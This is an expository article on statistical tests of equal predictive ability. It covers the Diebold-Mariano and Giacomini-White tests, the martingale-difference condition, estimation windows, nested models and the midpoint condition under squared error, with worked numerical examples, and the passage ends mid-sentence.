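# Tests of equal conditional predictive ability and the martingale-difference condition when forecasts are estimated

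## Comparing the accuracy of two forecasts: the basic concepts

A test of equal predictive ability is used to judge whether one of two forecasts of the same quantity is more accurate or was just luckier over the period observed. Economists run such tests on forecasts of inflation, output, exchange rates and bond returns. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a test of the strict hypothesis that nothing known when the forecasts are made helps to predict which will be closer. Their test became the standard tool for comparing a small model with a larger one that contains it. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, proved that forecasts from models with estimated parameters almost never satisfy that hypothesis. How much this matters depends on what "equally accurate" means, and the phrase has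 at least three easily confused meanings.

### Loss and the loss differential

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) illustrates the basic problem with two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose their mean squared errors are 1.80 and 1.92. The survey has the lower error, but one of the two would almost certainly have a lower error even if they were equally accurate in the long run.

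Some notation makes the problem precise. At date t two forecasts, f1ₜ and f2ₜ, are on the table for an outcome yₜ₊₁ one period later. The forecast errors are e1ₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − f1ₜ and e2ₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − f2ₜ. A loss function L turns each error into a cost. The usual choice is the squared error. The absolute error is another, and so is the "linex" function, exp(αe) − αe − 1, which penalises misses in one direction more heavily than misses in the other. The loss differential is the loss of forecast 1 minus the loss of forecast 2 in the same period:

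dₜ₊₁ = L(yₜ₊₁, f1ₜ) − L(yₜ₊₁, f2ₜ)

If the forecasts are 2 and 3 per cent and inflation is 2.4 per cent, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, so the loss differential is −0.20. A negative value means that forecast 1 had the smaller loss. In Diebold's example, with the survey as forecast 1, the average loss differential is −0.12, and we need to test whether an average of that size could easily arise by chance.

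### Zero on average, yet predictable

The information set, written Fₜ, is everything known when the forecasts are made; the full information set contains all past data. The conditional expectation E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] is the average value of the next loss differential given that knowledge, whereas the plain expectation E[dₜ₊₁] averages over everything that could have happened. A martingale difference sequence is a series whose expected next value, given the information set, is always zero. Compare these two series:

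A: +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1

B: +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1

Suppose every entry in two series is either 1 or −1. In series A, a coin toss decides the first entry and the signs then alternate. In series B, a new toss decides each entry. Both series average zero over time, and before any toss the expected value of every entry is zero. Only B is a martingale difference sequence, because each entry of A determines the next. If A were a series of loss differentials, the two forecasts would be equally accurate on average, but a forecaster who had seen the first entry could pick the better forecast in every later period by switching each time.

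A series whose conditional expectation is always zero also has an unconditional expectation of zero, because the unconditional expectation is an average of the conditional ones. Series A shows that the converse is false. A martingale difference sequence with finite variance also has no autocorrelation. For any earlier date s, the value dₛ is in the information set Fₜ, so E[dₛdₜ₊₁] = E[dₛ · E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ]] = 0. The size of the next value may still be predictable, because the definition restricts only its conditional mean.

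### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the test from which most of the later literature descends. Given n forecasts from each source, one computes the average loss differential, d̄, and divides it by an estimate of its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/n)

Here ω̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance, which is the variance of the series plus twice the sum of its autocovariances, ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …). The autocovariances are included because loss differentials often depend on their own past, and an average of dependent observations carries less information than an average of as many independent ones. If the expected loss differential is zero and the sample is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equal accuracy when DM falls outside ±1.96. The loss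 function need not be quadratic or even symmetric, and the forecast errors may be correlated and non-normal, with nonzero means.

The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. Using the wrong variance can distort the size. Suppose the correlation between loss differentials is 0.5 when they are one period apart and halves with each additional period. The long-run variance is then three times the ordinary variance. Using the ordinary variance makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.73, so a test meant to have a size of 5% rejects a true null about 26% of the time.

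The usual remedy is a HAC estimator, which estimates the long-run variance while allowing for autocorrelation and changing variance. The best-known version, due to Newey and West, adds up sample autocovariances with weights that fall linearly to zero as the lag grows. The choice of weights and cut-off affects the result, and *ForeComp* (2026), which describes a software package for these comparisons, lists eight variants of the Diebold-Mariano test that differ in such details. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) reports that, even with a HAC estimator, the test loses power as autocorrelation in the loss differential rises, and that past a certain threshold it has no power and spuriously rejects true nulls. The normal approximation also breaks down when the loss differential has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, and *Heavy Tails and Predictive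 Ability Testing* (2026) finds that a nominal 5% test can then reject a true null up to 70% of the time.

Diebold's single assumption is that the loss differential has a constant mean, autocovariances that depend only on the distance between two dates, and a finite, positive variance. These conditions are not quite sufficient. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the null is true but the statistic diverges with probability one. Dependence must also fade as the distance between dates grows, so that the average over a long sample converges to the true mean.

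The assumption involves no model, so the analyst can take the forecasts as given without knowing how anyone produced them. They may come from a survey, a betting market or an expert's judgement. In most academic comparisons, however, the researcher builds both forecasts from models and has to estimate the parameters first.

### Estimation windows and estimation error

In such a comparison, the researcher takes a historical sample of m + n observations, estimates each model on m of them, and forecasts the remaining n one at a time, using only data from before the date being forecast. Three schemes for updating the estimates are common. With a rolling window, the researcher re-estimates the parameters at every date on the latest m observations. With a fixed window, the researcher estimates them once, on the first m observations. With an expanding window, which many papers call recursive, the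 researcher re-estimates them at every date on all observations so far. If m = 120 months, the parameters for the hundredth forecast are estimated on months 100 to 219 with a rolling window, months 1 to 120 with a fixed window, and months 1 to 219 with an expanding window.

There is no settled rule for dividing the sample. A larger n gives more evidence about accuracy, but it leaves a smaller m and so worse parameter estimates. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, found that the ratio of n to m in published work ranged from 0.05 to 10.

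Estimation error is the gap between estimated parameters and their population values, which are the values they would take with unlimited data. Suppose yₜ₊₁ = c + εₜ₊₁, where the shocks ε are independent with mean zero and variance σ², and the forecast is the average of m past observations. The expected squared error is then σ² from the shock plus σ²/m from not knowing c, so with m = 20 estimation error raises it by 5%. Under an expanding window, the extra term shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. Under a rolling window, it stays at σ²/m, and because neighbouring windows share nearly all their observations, the error in one month's estimate largely carries over to the next. Under a fixed window, the same estimation error affects all n forecasts.

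A good model can forecast badly. The working-paper version of *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) therefore distinguishes the model from the forecasting method, which is the model together with its estimation procedure and estimation window.

### Three hypotheses of equal accuracy

Write β1 and β2 for the population values of the two models' parameters, and b1ₜ and b2ₜ for the estimates available at date t. The population null is that the models would have equal average loss if the forecaster knew the population values:

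E[L(yₜ₊₁, f1ₜ(β1)) − L(yₜ₊₁, f2ₜ(β2))] = 0

This is the hypothesis in West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*. The unconditional null replaces the population values with the estimates, and so concerns the forecasts that somebody could actually have issued:

E[L(yₜ₊₁, f1ₜ(b1ₜ)) − L(yₜ₊₁, f2ₜ(b2ₜ))] = 0

The conditional null keeps the estimates and adds the information set:

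E[L(yₜ₊₁, f1ₜ(b1ₜ)) − L(yₜ₊₁, f2ₜ(b2ₜ)) | Fₜ] = 0 for every t

For one-step forecasts, this last condition is that the loss differential is a martingale difference sequence.

The process yₜ₊₁ = c + εₜ₊₁ shows how the hypotheses differ. Following an example in Zhu and Timmermann, let forecast 1 be the average of the latest m observations and let forecast 2 always be zero. At the population value, forecast 1 equals c, and the expected difference in squared errors is −c², so the population null holds only if c = 0. With the estimated average, the expected difference is σ²/m − c², which is zero when c² = σ²/m. For σ = 1 and m = 25, this happens at c = 0.2, where ignoring the constant adds as much expected squared error as estimating it. The unconditional null is then true and the population null is false, while the reverse holds at c = 0. The conditional null is stricter than the unconditional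 null because it also requires that a forecaster who knows the latest average has no reason to prefer either forecast.

Conditioning is useful in practice because an average over the whole period can hide when one forecast is more accurate than another. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, compared professional forecasts of the US economy with simple statistical ones and found that the professionals typically did better in recessions, while the two differed little in calmer times. A forecaster who can recognise a recession under way could use this pattern to choose between them.

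The right hypothesis depends on the purpose. If the aim is to learn which model better describes the data, the population null is the natural choice. Diebold objects that out-of-sample forecasts are then a poor tool, because standard tests on the full sample address the same hypothesis with more data and more power. Giacomini and White accept much the same point and use it to argue for their own approach, which concerns the future performance of a forecasting method. Clark and McCracken still see a case for out-of-sample tests of models, because a sequence of forecasts can reveal changes in predictive ability over time that a full-sample test misses by construction.

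### West's approach and the problem of nested models

Testing the population null is awkward because nobody observes forecasts made with the population values. West worked out when the observed forecasts can be used instead. His theory lets m and n grow together, so that the estimates converge to the population values. The average loss differential is then approximately normal. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, divide its variance into three components: the long-run variance of the loss differential at the population values, a contribution from estimation error, and the covariance between the two. The weights on these components depend on the estimation window. When n equals m, the weight on the estimation error component is 1 for a fixed window, 2/3 for a rolling one and about 0.61 for an expanding one.

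The analyst can ignore the effect of parameter estimation in one important case. If the analyst estimates the parameters by least squares and also measures accuracy by squared error, the expected loss is flat at the population parameter values because they minimize it. Small estimation errors then barely change the expected loss, so the estimation components drop out and the Diebold-Mariano statistic needs no adjustment. The estimation components also drop out when n is very small relative to m.

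West's theory requires the variance to be positive, a condition that nested models violate under the population null. Two models are nested when the larger contains every predictor of the smaller plus some extra ones. Economists often compare such models, for instance when they ask whether adding interest rates improves an inflation forecast based only on past inflation. Under the population null, the extra predictors have coefficients of zero, so at the population values both models produce the same forecast at every date. The loss differential is therefore zero in every period, and so is its variance. The numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic then both shrink to zero.

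The example with a constant shows the mechanics. The zero forecast is the small model, the estimated average is the large one, and under the population null c = 0. Let aₜ be the average of the latest m shocks. The loss differential is

dₜ₊₁ = (εₜ₊₁ − aₜ)² − ε²ₜ₊₁ = aₜ² − 2aₜεₜ₊₁

and since aₜ has variance σ²/m, the standard deviation of dₜ₊₁ is roughly 2σ²/√m. For σ = 1 it is about 0.2 when m = 100 and 0.02 when m = 10,000. The sum over all n forecasts behaves better than the individual terms. Its expected value is nσ²/m, and the part that comes from 2aₜεₜ₊₁ has a standard deviation of 2σ²√(n/m). If n and m grow in proportion, neither vanishes. This is the insight on which Clark and McCracken and McCracken built a separate theory for nested models: the sum has a usable limiting distribution, but not a normal one. Its form involves integrals of Brownian motion (the continuous-time version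 of a random walk), and it depends on the ratio n/m and the number of extra predictors. Tables of critical values exist for well-behaved errors. Otherwise the analyst has to simulate them.

The expected value nσ²/m is positive, which counts against the larger model even though the population null is true. Estimating a useless parameter adds noise, so analysts who use normal critical values will tend to find too little evidence in favour of larger models. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, later removed much of the computational burden by showing that, in large samples, the nested-model statistic for an expanding window equals a constant plus the difference between two ordinary Wald statistics for the extra coefficients, one from the full sample and one from the initial estimation sample.

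The difficulty can also arise when neither model nests the other. Each may have predictors that the other lacks, while only the shared predictors, or none at all, have predictive power. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, treat this case, in which an analyst cannot tell beforehand whether the variance vanishes. They add a small amount of artificial random noise to the numerator of the statistic and a matching term to the denominator. The noise dominates when the models overlap heavily and is negligible otherwise.

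The variance vanishes only because m grows without limit, so Giacomini and White instead keep m fixed while n grows. The average aₜ in the example then does not converge, the standard deviation of the loss differential stays near 2σ²/√m, and nested models need no special theory. Fixing m also changes the hypothesis. As Clark and McCracken explain, when the extra coefficients are not zero, any theory in which the estimates converge makes the larger model the more accurate one, so a small model's bias cannot balance a large model's estimation error. With m fixed, the two can balance. A fixed m also rules out the expanding window, because estimation error disappears as the window grows.

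## The Giacomini-White test: hypothesis, statistic and decision rule

Giacomini and White released their test as a working paper in 2003 and published it in a journal in 2006. The theorem, assumptions and formulas given here for the conditional test come from the 2003 version. The 2006 article adds a test of the unconditional null, for which the working paper has no separate statistic.

### Why the estimation window stays finite

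Giacomini and White had in mind a forecaster who must choose between two forecasts for the next period using estimated parameters. Suppose again that yₜ₊₁ = c + εₜ₊₁ with σ = 1, now with c = 0.1. At the population value, the model with a constant beats the zero forecast by c² = 0.01. If the forecaster estimates the constant from the latest m = 25 observations, the expected difference σ²/m − c² is 0.03 in favour of the zero forecast. With 400 observations, it is 0.0075 in favour of the estimated constant. Given enough data, a test of the population null will favour the model with the constant in both cases, which is the wrong choice for the forecaster who uses 25 observations.

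The estimation procedure also matters, because the Giacomini-White test compares the forecasts that each estimator actually produces. Least squares and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients toward zero, can converge to the same population values. A null hypothesis defined at those values treats their forecasts as identical, although one may be much noisier than the other in a short sample. The Giacomini-White test also allows Bayesian and non-parametric estimators, as well as weights that favour recent observations.

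Giacomini and White also doubt that economic relationships stay constant long enough to justify using all past data. Statistical agencies change their definitions, budgets and staff, and governments change the laws that firms operate under. A forecaster who suspects such changes has a reason to discard old observations, so the choice of m affects accuracy and should be evaluated along with the model. In West's theory, by contrast, the split between m and n is arbitrary.

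Keeping m finite while n grows preserves estimation error in the limit, so nested models need no special theory. It also means that the loss differential depends only on the new outcome and at most the latest m observations, so if dependence in the data fades over time, it fades in the loss differential too.

The drawback is that the theory describes samples in which m is small relative to n. Clark and McCracken point this out and add that there is little simulation evidence on how large n must be. An analyst with m = 120 and n = 100 is relying on an approximation designed for a rather different sample.

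### From the conditional null to a statistic

The conditional null for one-step forecasts is E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = 0 for every t. Under squared error loss, this requires the conditional mean of the outcome to lie halfway between the two forecasts, unless they coincide. Conditional expectations are not directly observable, so the test uses averages to check an implication of the null.

Let hₜ be any variable known at date t. Under the null,

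E[hₜdₜ₊₁] = E[hₜ · E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ]] = 0

Since dₜ₊₁ also has mean zero under the null, this expectation is the covariance between hₜ and dₜ₊₁. The loss differential must therefore be uncorrelated with every variable the forecaster knows and every function of those variables.

Conversely, suppose E[hₜdₜ₊₁] = 0 for every possible hₜ. If we choose hₜ = E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ], the conditional expectation, then E[hₜdₜ₊₁] = E[hₜ²]. A square averages zero only if it is always zero, so the conditional null must be true. In practice, an analyst does not know this conditional expectation and cannot try every other hₜ with a finite sample.

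Giacomini and White therefore ask the analyst to pick a short list of q variables known at the forecast date. This list is the test function, and hₜ now stands for the whole list, written as a column. To compute the statistic, the analyst multiplies each variable by the next loss differential, which gives Zₜ₊₁ = hₜdₜ₊₁, and averages the products over the n forecasts to get Z̄. The analyst then estimates their variance and combines the two:

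Ω̂ = (1/n) Σ Zₜ₊₁Z′ₜ₊₁

GW = n · Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄

GW is a Wald statistic, which measures how far a set of averages lies from zero relative to their sampling variability. If the null is true and n is large, GW approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables. The 5% critical values are 3.84 for q = 1, 5.99 for q = 2 and 7.81 for q = 3.

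With a constant test function, hₜ = 1, the formula reduces to n times the squared mean of the loss differential, divided by its mean square. Suppose n = 100, the mean loss differential is 0.10 and the mean square is 0.25. Then

GW = 100 × 0.10² / 0.25 = 4.0

which exceeds 3.84, so the test rejects the conditional null at the 5% level. The square root of the statistic, 2.0, is the version that Zhu and Timmermann analyse, and the analyst compares it with the normal critical value of 1.96.

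The theorem has three assumptions:

- The data and the test function are "mixing", meaning that events far apart in time are close to independent. This excludes series with unit roots, such as random walks, but the distribution of the data may change over time.
- Each element of Zₜ₊₁ has somewhat more than two finite moments, with a bound that holds for all dates. With a constant test function and squared error loss, it is enough for the forecast errors to have somewhat more than four.
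- The average variance matrix of Zₜ₊₁ stays away from singularity. This fails if the two forecasts always coincide or if the test function contains the same variable twice.

Because hₜ is known at date t, each element of Zₜ₊₁ is a martingale difference sequence under the null, so a central limit theorem makes √n · Z̄ approximately normal. Since m is finite, dependence among the products ZₜZ′ₜ also fades over time, and a law of large numbers ensures that Ω̂ approaches the true variance. Together, these two results give the chi-squared limit. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) restates the result as Theorem 1 of the 2006 article.

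### Why the plain sample variance is enough

Ω̂ contains no autocovariances, although loss differentials are often autocorrelated. With a single test variable, the variance of √n · Z̄ is

(1/n) [Σ E[Z²ₜ₊₁] + 2 Σ E[Zₛ₊₁Zₜ₊₁]]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of dates with s < t. At date t, the earlier product Zₛ₊₁ is already known. So E[Zₛ₊₁Zₜ₊₁] = E[Zₛ₊₁hₜ · E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ]], and under the conditional null this is zero for every pair. Only the mean squares remain, and these are what Ω̂ estimates. There is no need to subtract the sample mean either, because under the null the true mean is zero. Subtracting it in the example would reduce the variance estimate from 0.25 to 0.24 and raise the statistic from 4.0 to 4.17.

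The argument fails if the conditional null is false, even if the two forecasts are equally accurate on average. Suppose the loss differentials in the example have the autocorrelation pattern from the previous section, which makes the long-run variance three times the ordinary variance. With 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 in the denominator, the statistic is about 1.4, far below 3.84. The value of 4.0 would then be poor evidence that forecast 2 is more accurate on average.

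Rejecting the conditional null would still be correct in this case, since autocorrelation makes the loss differential predictable. But the constant test function was not designed to detect autocorrelation, and the test would reject because its variance estimate is too small. The rejection would therefore not be evidence that the forecasts differ in average accuracy.

Giacomini and White give two ways to compute the statistic with ordinary regression software. The first regresses a column of ones on the products hₜdₜ₊₁, with no intercept, and multiplies the uncentred R² by n, which gives exactly GW. In the example, n = 100 and R² = 0.04, so GW = 4.0. The second regresses dₜ₊₁ on hₜ and again takes nR². This version is more intuitive because it measures how well the test function predicts the loss differential, but it also requires the expected square of dₜ₊₁ given the information set to be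 constant.

That assumption is hard to defend under squared error loss. The difference in squared errors factors as

dₜ₊₁ = e1²ₜ₊₁ − e2²ₜ₊₁ = (f2ₜ − f1ₜ)(e1ₜ₊₁ + e2ₜ₊₁)

The gap between the forecasts is known at date t, and when it is small, the loss differential is usually small too. With rolling windows the gap often changes slowly, so large loss differentials tend to follow large ones. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, shows that this matters when the test function includes the latest loss differential. In an artificial example where the null is true, a nominal 5% test that ignored the changing variance rejected it 16% to 19% of the time, even with 1,000 forecasts. The regression on a column of ones avoids the problem and is no harder to run.

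### Forecasts several periods ahead

For forecasts made k > 1 periods ahead at date t, the loss differential is dₜ₊ₖ and the null becomes E[dₜ₊ₖ | Fₜ] = 0. This null no longer implies that the loss differential is a martingale difference sequence, because the periods covered by successive forecasts overlap. For example, twelve-month inflation forecasts made in January and February have eleven months in common, so an oil shock in June affects the errors of both. The resulting correlation does not contradict the null, because the shock was unknown when either forecast was made.

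The null does restrict how far the correlation can extend. Forecasts made k or more periods apart do not overlap in this way, because the outcome of the earlier one is known when the forecaster makes the later one. The autocovariances of Zₜ₊ₖ = hₜdₜ₊ₖ are therefore zero from lag k onward, and the variance estimator needs only the first k − 1:

Ω̃ = (1/n) Σ Zₜ₊ₖZ′ₜ₊ₖ + (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ Σ (Zₜ₊ₖZ′ₜ₊ₖ₋ⱼ + Zₜ₊ₖ₋ⱼZ′ₜ₊ₖ), for j = 1, …, k − 1

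This is a HAC estimator whose cut-off comes from the forecast horizon. The statistic is n · Z̄′ Ω̃⁻¹ Z̄ and has the same chi-squared limit, but the proof needs a different central limit theorem and a faster decline in dependence. When k = 1, the sum over j is empty and the formula reduces to the one-step version.

Suppose the forecasts in the example were for two periods ahead and the average product of neighbouring loss differentials were 0.10. With a weight of 1, the variance estimate is 0.25 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.45. The statistic falls from 4.0 to 2.2, so the test no longer rejects.

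The weights wⱼ must approach 1 as n grows. Newey-West weights do so only if their cut-off grows with the sample. Analysts do not always use the variance estimator specified in the theorem. Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018), in *Predicting relative forecasting performance*, use a Newey-West estimator with a cut-off of 0.75n^(1/3) at all horizons. With 400 monthly forecasts this is 5 or 6 lags, whereas a twelve-month horizon allows correlation at up to 11 lags. They report that alternative variance estimators gave similar results.

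### Choosing the test function

The obvious first element of hₜ is a constant. Giacomini and White suggest adding measures of past relative performance, or business-cycle indicators if one forecast may do better in recessions. A common choice, which they used in their simulations, is hₜ = (1, dₜ), the constant and the latest loss differential. With this choice, the test checks jointly whether the mean loss differential is zero and whether consecutive loss differentials are unrelated.

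The choice of test function can greatly change the result. Series A from the previous section alternates between +1 and −1, so its average is zero over any even number of periods, and GW with a constant test function is also zero. Adding the latest loss differential to the test function introduces the product dₜdₜ₊₁, which is −1 in every period. With 100 values of both dₜ₊₁ and dₜdₜ₊₁, GW is then 100, against a critical value of 5.99.

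A larger sample would not fix the failure with the constant. For any test function, the conditional null can be false because the loss differential is predictable, even though the differential is uncorrelated with every variable in it. Giacomini and White prove that the probability of rejection approaches 1 as n grows only when the average of E[Zₜ₊₁] stays away from zero. Their null and this alternative do not cover all the possibilities. If the test does not reject, the analyst has found no evidence of predictability from the chosen variables, but the conditional null may still be false because of some other variable.

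A less extreme example is probably closer to what economists see in practice. Suppose recessions occupy 20% of months, and forecast 1's expected loss is 0.4 lower than forecast 2's in recessions and 0.1 higher at other times. The two forecasts are equally accurate on average, since 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. Suppose also that the loss differential has a mean square of 1 in both states and is otherwise unpredictable.

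With 100 forecasts and a test function consisting of a constant and a recession indicator, GW averages about 6, compared with 2 when the null is true. Replacing the indicator with the latest loss differential lowers the average to at most about 2.2. Past performance is somewhat informative about whether the economy is in recession, but individual loss differentials are so noisy that 100 of them provide almost no information.

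Including every variable that might matter lowers the test's power, because each irrelevant one adds noise and raises the critical value. In the first example, suppose the analyst adds the latest loss differential to the constant, and that dₜdₜ₊₁ has an average of 0.03 and a mean square of 0.09. If the two products are uncorrelated, the new variable adds 100 × 0.03² / 0.09 = 1.0 to the statistic, bringing it to 5.0. This is below the critical value of 5.99, so the test no longer rejects, as it did with the constant alone. If a single relevant variable gives the test 80% power at the 5% level, adding nine useless ones cuts the power to a little over 40%.

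Granziera and Sekhposyan use this to interpret conflicting results. If the test of average accuracy does not reject but the conditional test does, the forecasts may be equally good on average while their relative performance is predictable. The opposite pattern can occur when the test function contains weak predictors, or when the HAC estimator makes the test of average accuracy reject too often, even though forecasts that differ on average cannot satisfy the conditional null. They pair the constant with one variable at a time, which limits the loss of power and makes a rejection easier to interpret, but requires many tests, some of which will reject by chance.

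Giacomini and White regard the freedom to choose the test function as a shortcoming but also an advantage, because it lets the analyst direct the test's power toward the differences that matter for the decision at hand. They mention methods from Bierens and from Stinchcombe and White that can detect any departure from the null in a large enough sample, but do not build them into their test. In most applications, the result depends on which variables the analyst chooses to try. It seems best to make that choice before looking at the loss differentials, because an analyst who searches through many test functions at the 5% level and reports the one that rejects will reject a true null more than 5% of the time.

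### From a rejection to a choice of forecast

A rejection does not by itself identify the better forecast. In the recession example neither forecast is better overall, and the useful conclusion is that the forecaster should switch between them. Giacomini and White propose a rule with two steps:

1. Regress the loss differential on the test function over the n evaluated forecasts, and keep the estimated coefficients α̂. The rule is meant for cases in which the test has rejected the conditional null.
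2. Multiply the coefficients by the latest value of the test function to predict the next loss differential, h′α̂. Choose forecast 2 if the prediction exceeds a threshold c, and forecast 1 if it is below c.

With c = 0, the forecaster picks the forecast with the lower predicted loss. A positive threshold favours forecast 1 when the predicted losses are close, which makes sense if forecast 1 is the established method and switching is costly.

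In the recession example, with enough data the regression gives an intercept of 0.1 and a coefficient of −0.5 on the recession indicator. The predicted loss differential is 0.1 in normal times, so the forecaster uses forecast 2, and −0.4 in recessions, so the forecaster uses forecast 1. Compared with always using forecast 1, switching lowers the loss by 0.1 in 80% of months, or 0.08 per month on average. Compared with always using forecast 2, it lowers the loss by 0.4 in 20% of months, which is also 0.08 per month on average. Because the two forecasts have the same average loss, a test of average accuracy would have given the forecaster no reason to look for this gain.

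Giacomini and White also suggest plotting the predicted loss differentials over the evaluation period and calculating how often the rule would have chosen forecast 2. In the example, the share is 80%. They report this share, with c = 0, beside each test in their macroeconomic application, and later papers also report it. For example, *Realized Stochastic Volatility Models with Skew-t Distributions* (2024) reports "win proportions" for pairs of volatility models.

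These shares are easy to overinterpret because they count predicted rather than actual wins. A forecast with a tiny predicted advantage in every period gets a share of 100%. The coefficients also come from the whole evaluation period, so the rule's choice for an early date uses later data, and nobody could have made it at the time. Granziera and Sekhposyan avoid this problem by estimating the coefficients on a rolling window of past loss differentials and applying them only to later forecasts.

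A rejection suggests that relative accuracy is predictable. Granziera and Sekhposyan also take it as evidence of misspecification, but they see three drawbacks to rebuilding the models. The test does not show what form the misspecification takes, a richer model may overfit, and re-estimating everything is burdensome. The decision rule needs only the existing forecasts and their past losses, but it handles just two forecasts at a time. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, extend the conditional test to larger sets, which may mix nested and non-nested models.

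### The unconditional null in the 2006 article

The 2003 working paper presents conditional testing as an alternative to West's approach. In the abstract of the published article, Giacomini and White take a broader view, describing unconditional objectives as a special case of conditional ones and calling both informative. The special case arises because they allow the information set to be smaller than the full one. If it contains nothing, the conditional null becomes the unconditional null.

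The shortcut for the variance does not work with an empty information set, because it requires past loss differentials to be in that set. When they are not, they can be correlated with future ones. As McCracken (2019) explains in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, the Giacomini-White article therefore divides the average loss differential by a standard error based on a consistent estimate of the long-run variance, and proves in Theorem 4 that the result is approximately standard normal. An analyst therefore needs a HAC estimator here even for one-step forecasts.

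This statistic is numerically the same as the Diebold-Mariano statistic. Giacomini and White add a reason to use normal critical values when the forecasts come from estimated models, including nested ones. Clark and McCracken note that the variance in this test differs from West's even when his corrections for estimation error drop out, because it is the long-run variance of the loss differential with estimated parameters rather than population ones.

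The article contains two easily confused statistics with the same numerator. Dividing by the plain mean square gives a test of the conditional null with a constant test function, while dividing by the long-run variance gives a test of the unconditional null. The distinction matters most with rolling windows, which can make the loss differential autocorrelated over as many as m − 1 lags even when the shocks are independent. McCracken shows by counterexample that Theorem 4 fails for fixed windows, which it is also meant to cover.

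## What equal conditional accuracy requires under squared error

Under squared error, two different forecasts have the same expected loss given the full information set only if the conditional mean of the outcome lies halfway between them. The proof, which the previous section omitted, is short and shows how strongly the conditional null restricts the forecasts and the data.

### The midpoint condition

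Write μₜ = E[yₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] for the conditional mean of the outcome, which is the best possible forecast under squared error. As before, the loss differential factors into the gap between the forecasts and the sum of their errors, because the outcome cancels from e1ₜ₊₁ − e2ₜ₊₁:

dₜ₊₁ = (f2ₜ − f1ₜ)(e1ₜ₊₁ + e2ₜ₊₁)

The gap is known at date t, so we can move it outside the conditional expectation:

E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = (f2ₜ − f1ₜ) · E[e1ₜ₊₁ + e2ₜ₊₁ | Fₜ]

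= (f2ₜ − f1ₜ)(2μₜ − f1ₜ − f2ₜ)

The product is zero if and only if one of its factors is zero. At every date, therefore, either the two forecasts coincide or

μₜ = (f1ₜ + f2ₜ)/2

This equation is the midpoint condition. The same argument works for forecasts k periods ahead, with μₜ as the conditional mean of yₜ₊ₖ.

When the two forecasts coincide, the loss differential is zero, however inaccurate they are. This can happen on some dates if a selection procedure drops all the extra predictors, reducing the larger model to the smaller one. The midpoint condition therefore has to hold only on dates when the forecasts differ.

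Suppose the forecasts are 2 and 3. Their expected squared errors are equal if the conditional mean is 2.5. If it is 2.6, the expected loss differential is (3 − 2)(5.2 − 5) = 0.20 in favour of the forecast of 3, and if it is 2.4, the differential is −0.20. In general, the expected differential is twice the gap between the forecasts times the amount by which the conditional mean exceeds their midpoint. Forecasts of 2.4 and 2.6 have the same midpoint but a gap of only 0.2, so a conditional mean of 2.6 gives an expected differential of 0.04.

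A smaller gap between the forecasts makes the expected loss differential smaller but no harder to detect, because the standard deviation of the loss differential shrinks in the same proportion. Power depends on how far the conditional mean of the outcome is from the midpoint of the forecasts, relative to the standard deviation of the outcome around its conditional mean. If that standard deviation is 1 and the conditional mean is always 0.1 above the midpoint, a 5% test with a constant test function needs roughly 800 forecasts for 80% power, whether the gap is always 1 or always 0.2.

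Given the information set, the expected squared error of a forecast f is the conditional variance of the outcome plus (μₜ − f)², where μₜ is the conditional mean. The variance is the same for both forecasts and cancels from the comparison, so changes in volatility cannot make the null true or false. Two forecasts tie when they are equally far from μₜ. If the forecasts differ, μₜ must therefore lie midway between them.

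The 2003 working paper by Giacomini and White states and proves that the midpoint condition is both necessary and sufficient for equal conditional accuracy, including when the forecasts are identical. McCracken, in the paper on the existence of the conditional null, instead attributes necessity to Giacomini and White and sufficiency to Zhu and Timmermann. Giacomini and White used the result to generate artificial data that satisfy their null. Zhu and Timmermann assume that the forecasts always differ, prove the equivalence again, and base their critique on it. Their critique is that if the forecasts contain estimation error, the conditional mean of the outcome has to depend on that error too.

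### What the condition implies for the forecast errors

Call the expected forecast error, given the information set, the conditional bias. Substituting the midpoint condition into the definitions of the two errors gives

E[e1ₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = (f2ₜ − f1ₜ)/2

E[e2ₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = −(f2ₜ − f1ₜ)/2

The conditional biases must be equal in size and opposite in sign in every period. In the example with forecasts of 2 and 3, forecast 1 is too low by 0.5 on average and forecast 2 is too high by 0.5. If next month's forecasts are 2 and 2.2, the biases must each shrink to 0.1. It is not enough for one method to be generally too low and the other generally too high by a similar amount.

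Each forecaster could therefore remove the bias by moving halfway towards the other forecast, so neither forecast makes full use of the available information except on dates when the two coincide. A good forecaster can satisfy the null only if the competing forecast is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose instead that one forecast is fully efficient, so that its error is a martingale difference sequence. If this is forecast 1, then f1ₜ = μₜ and the expected loss differential becomes

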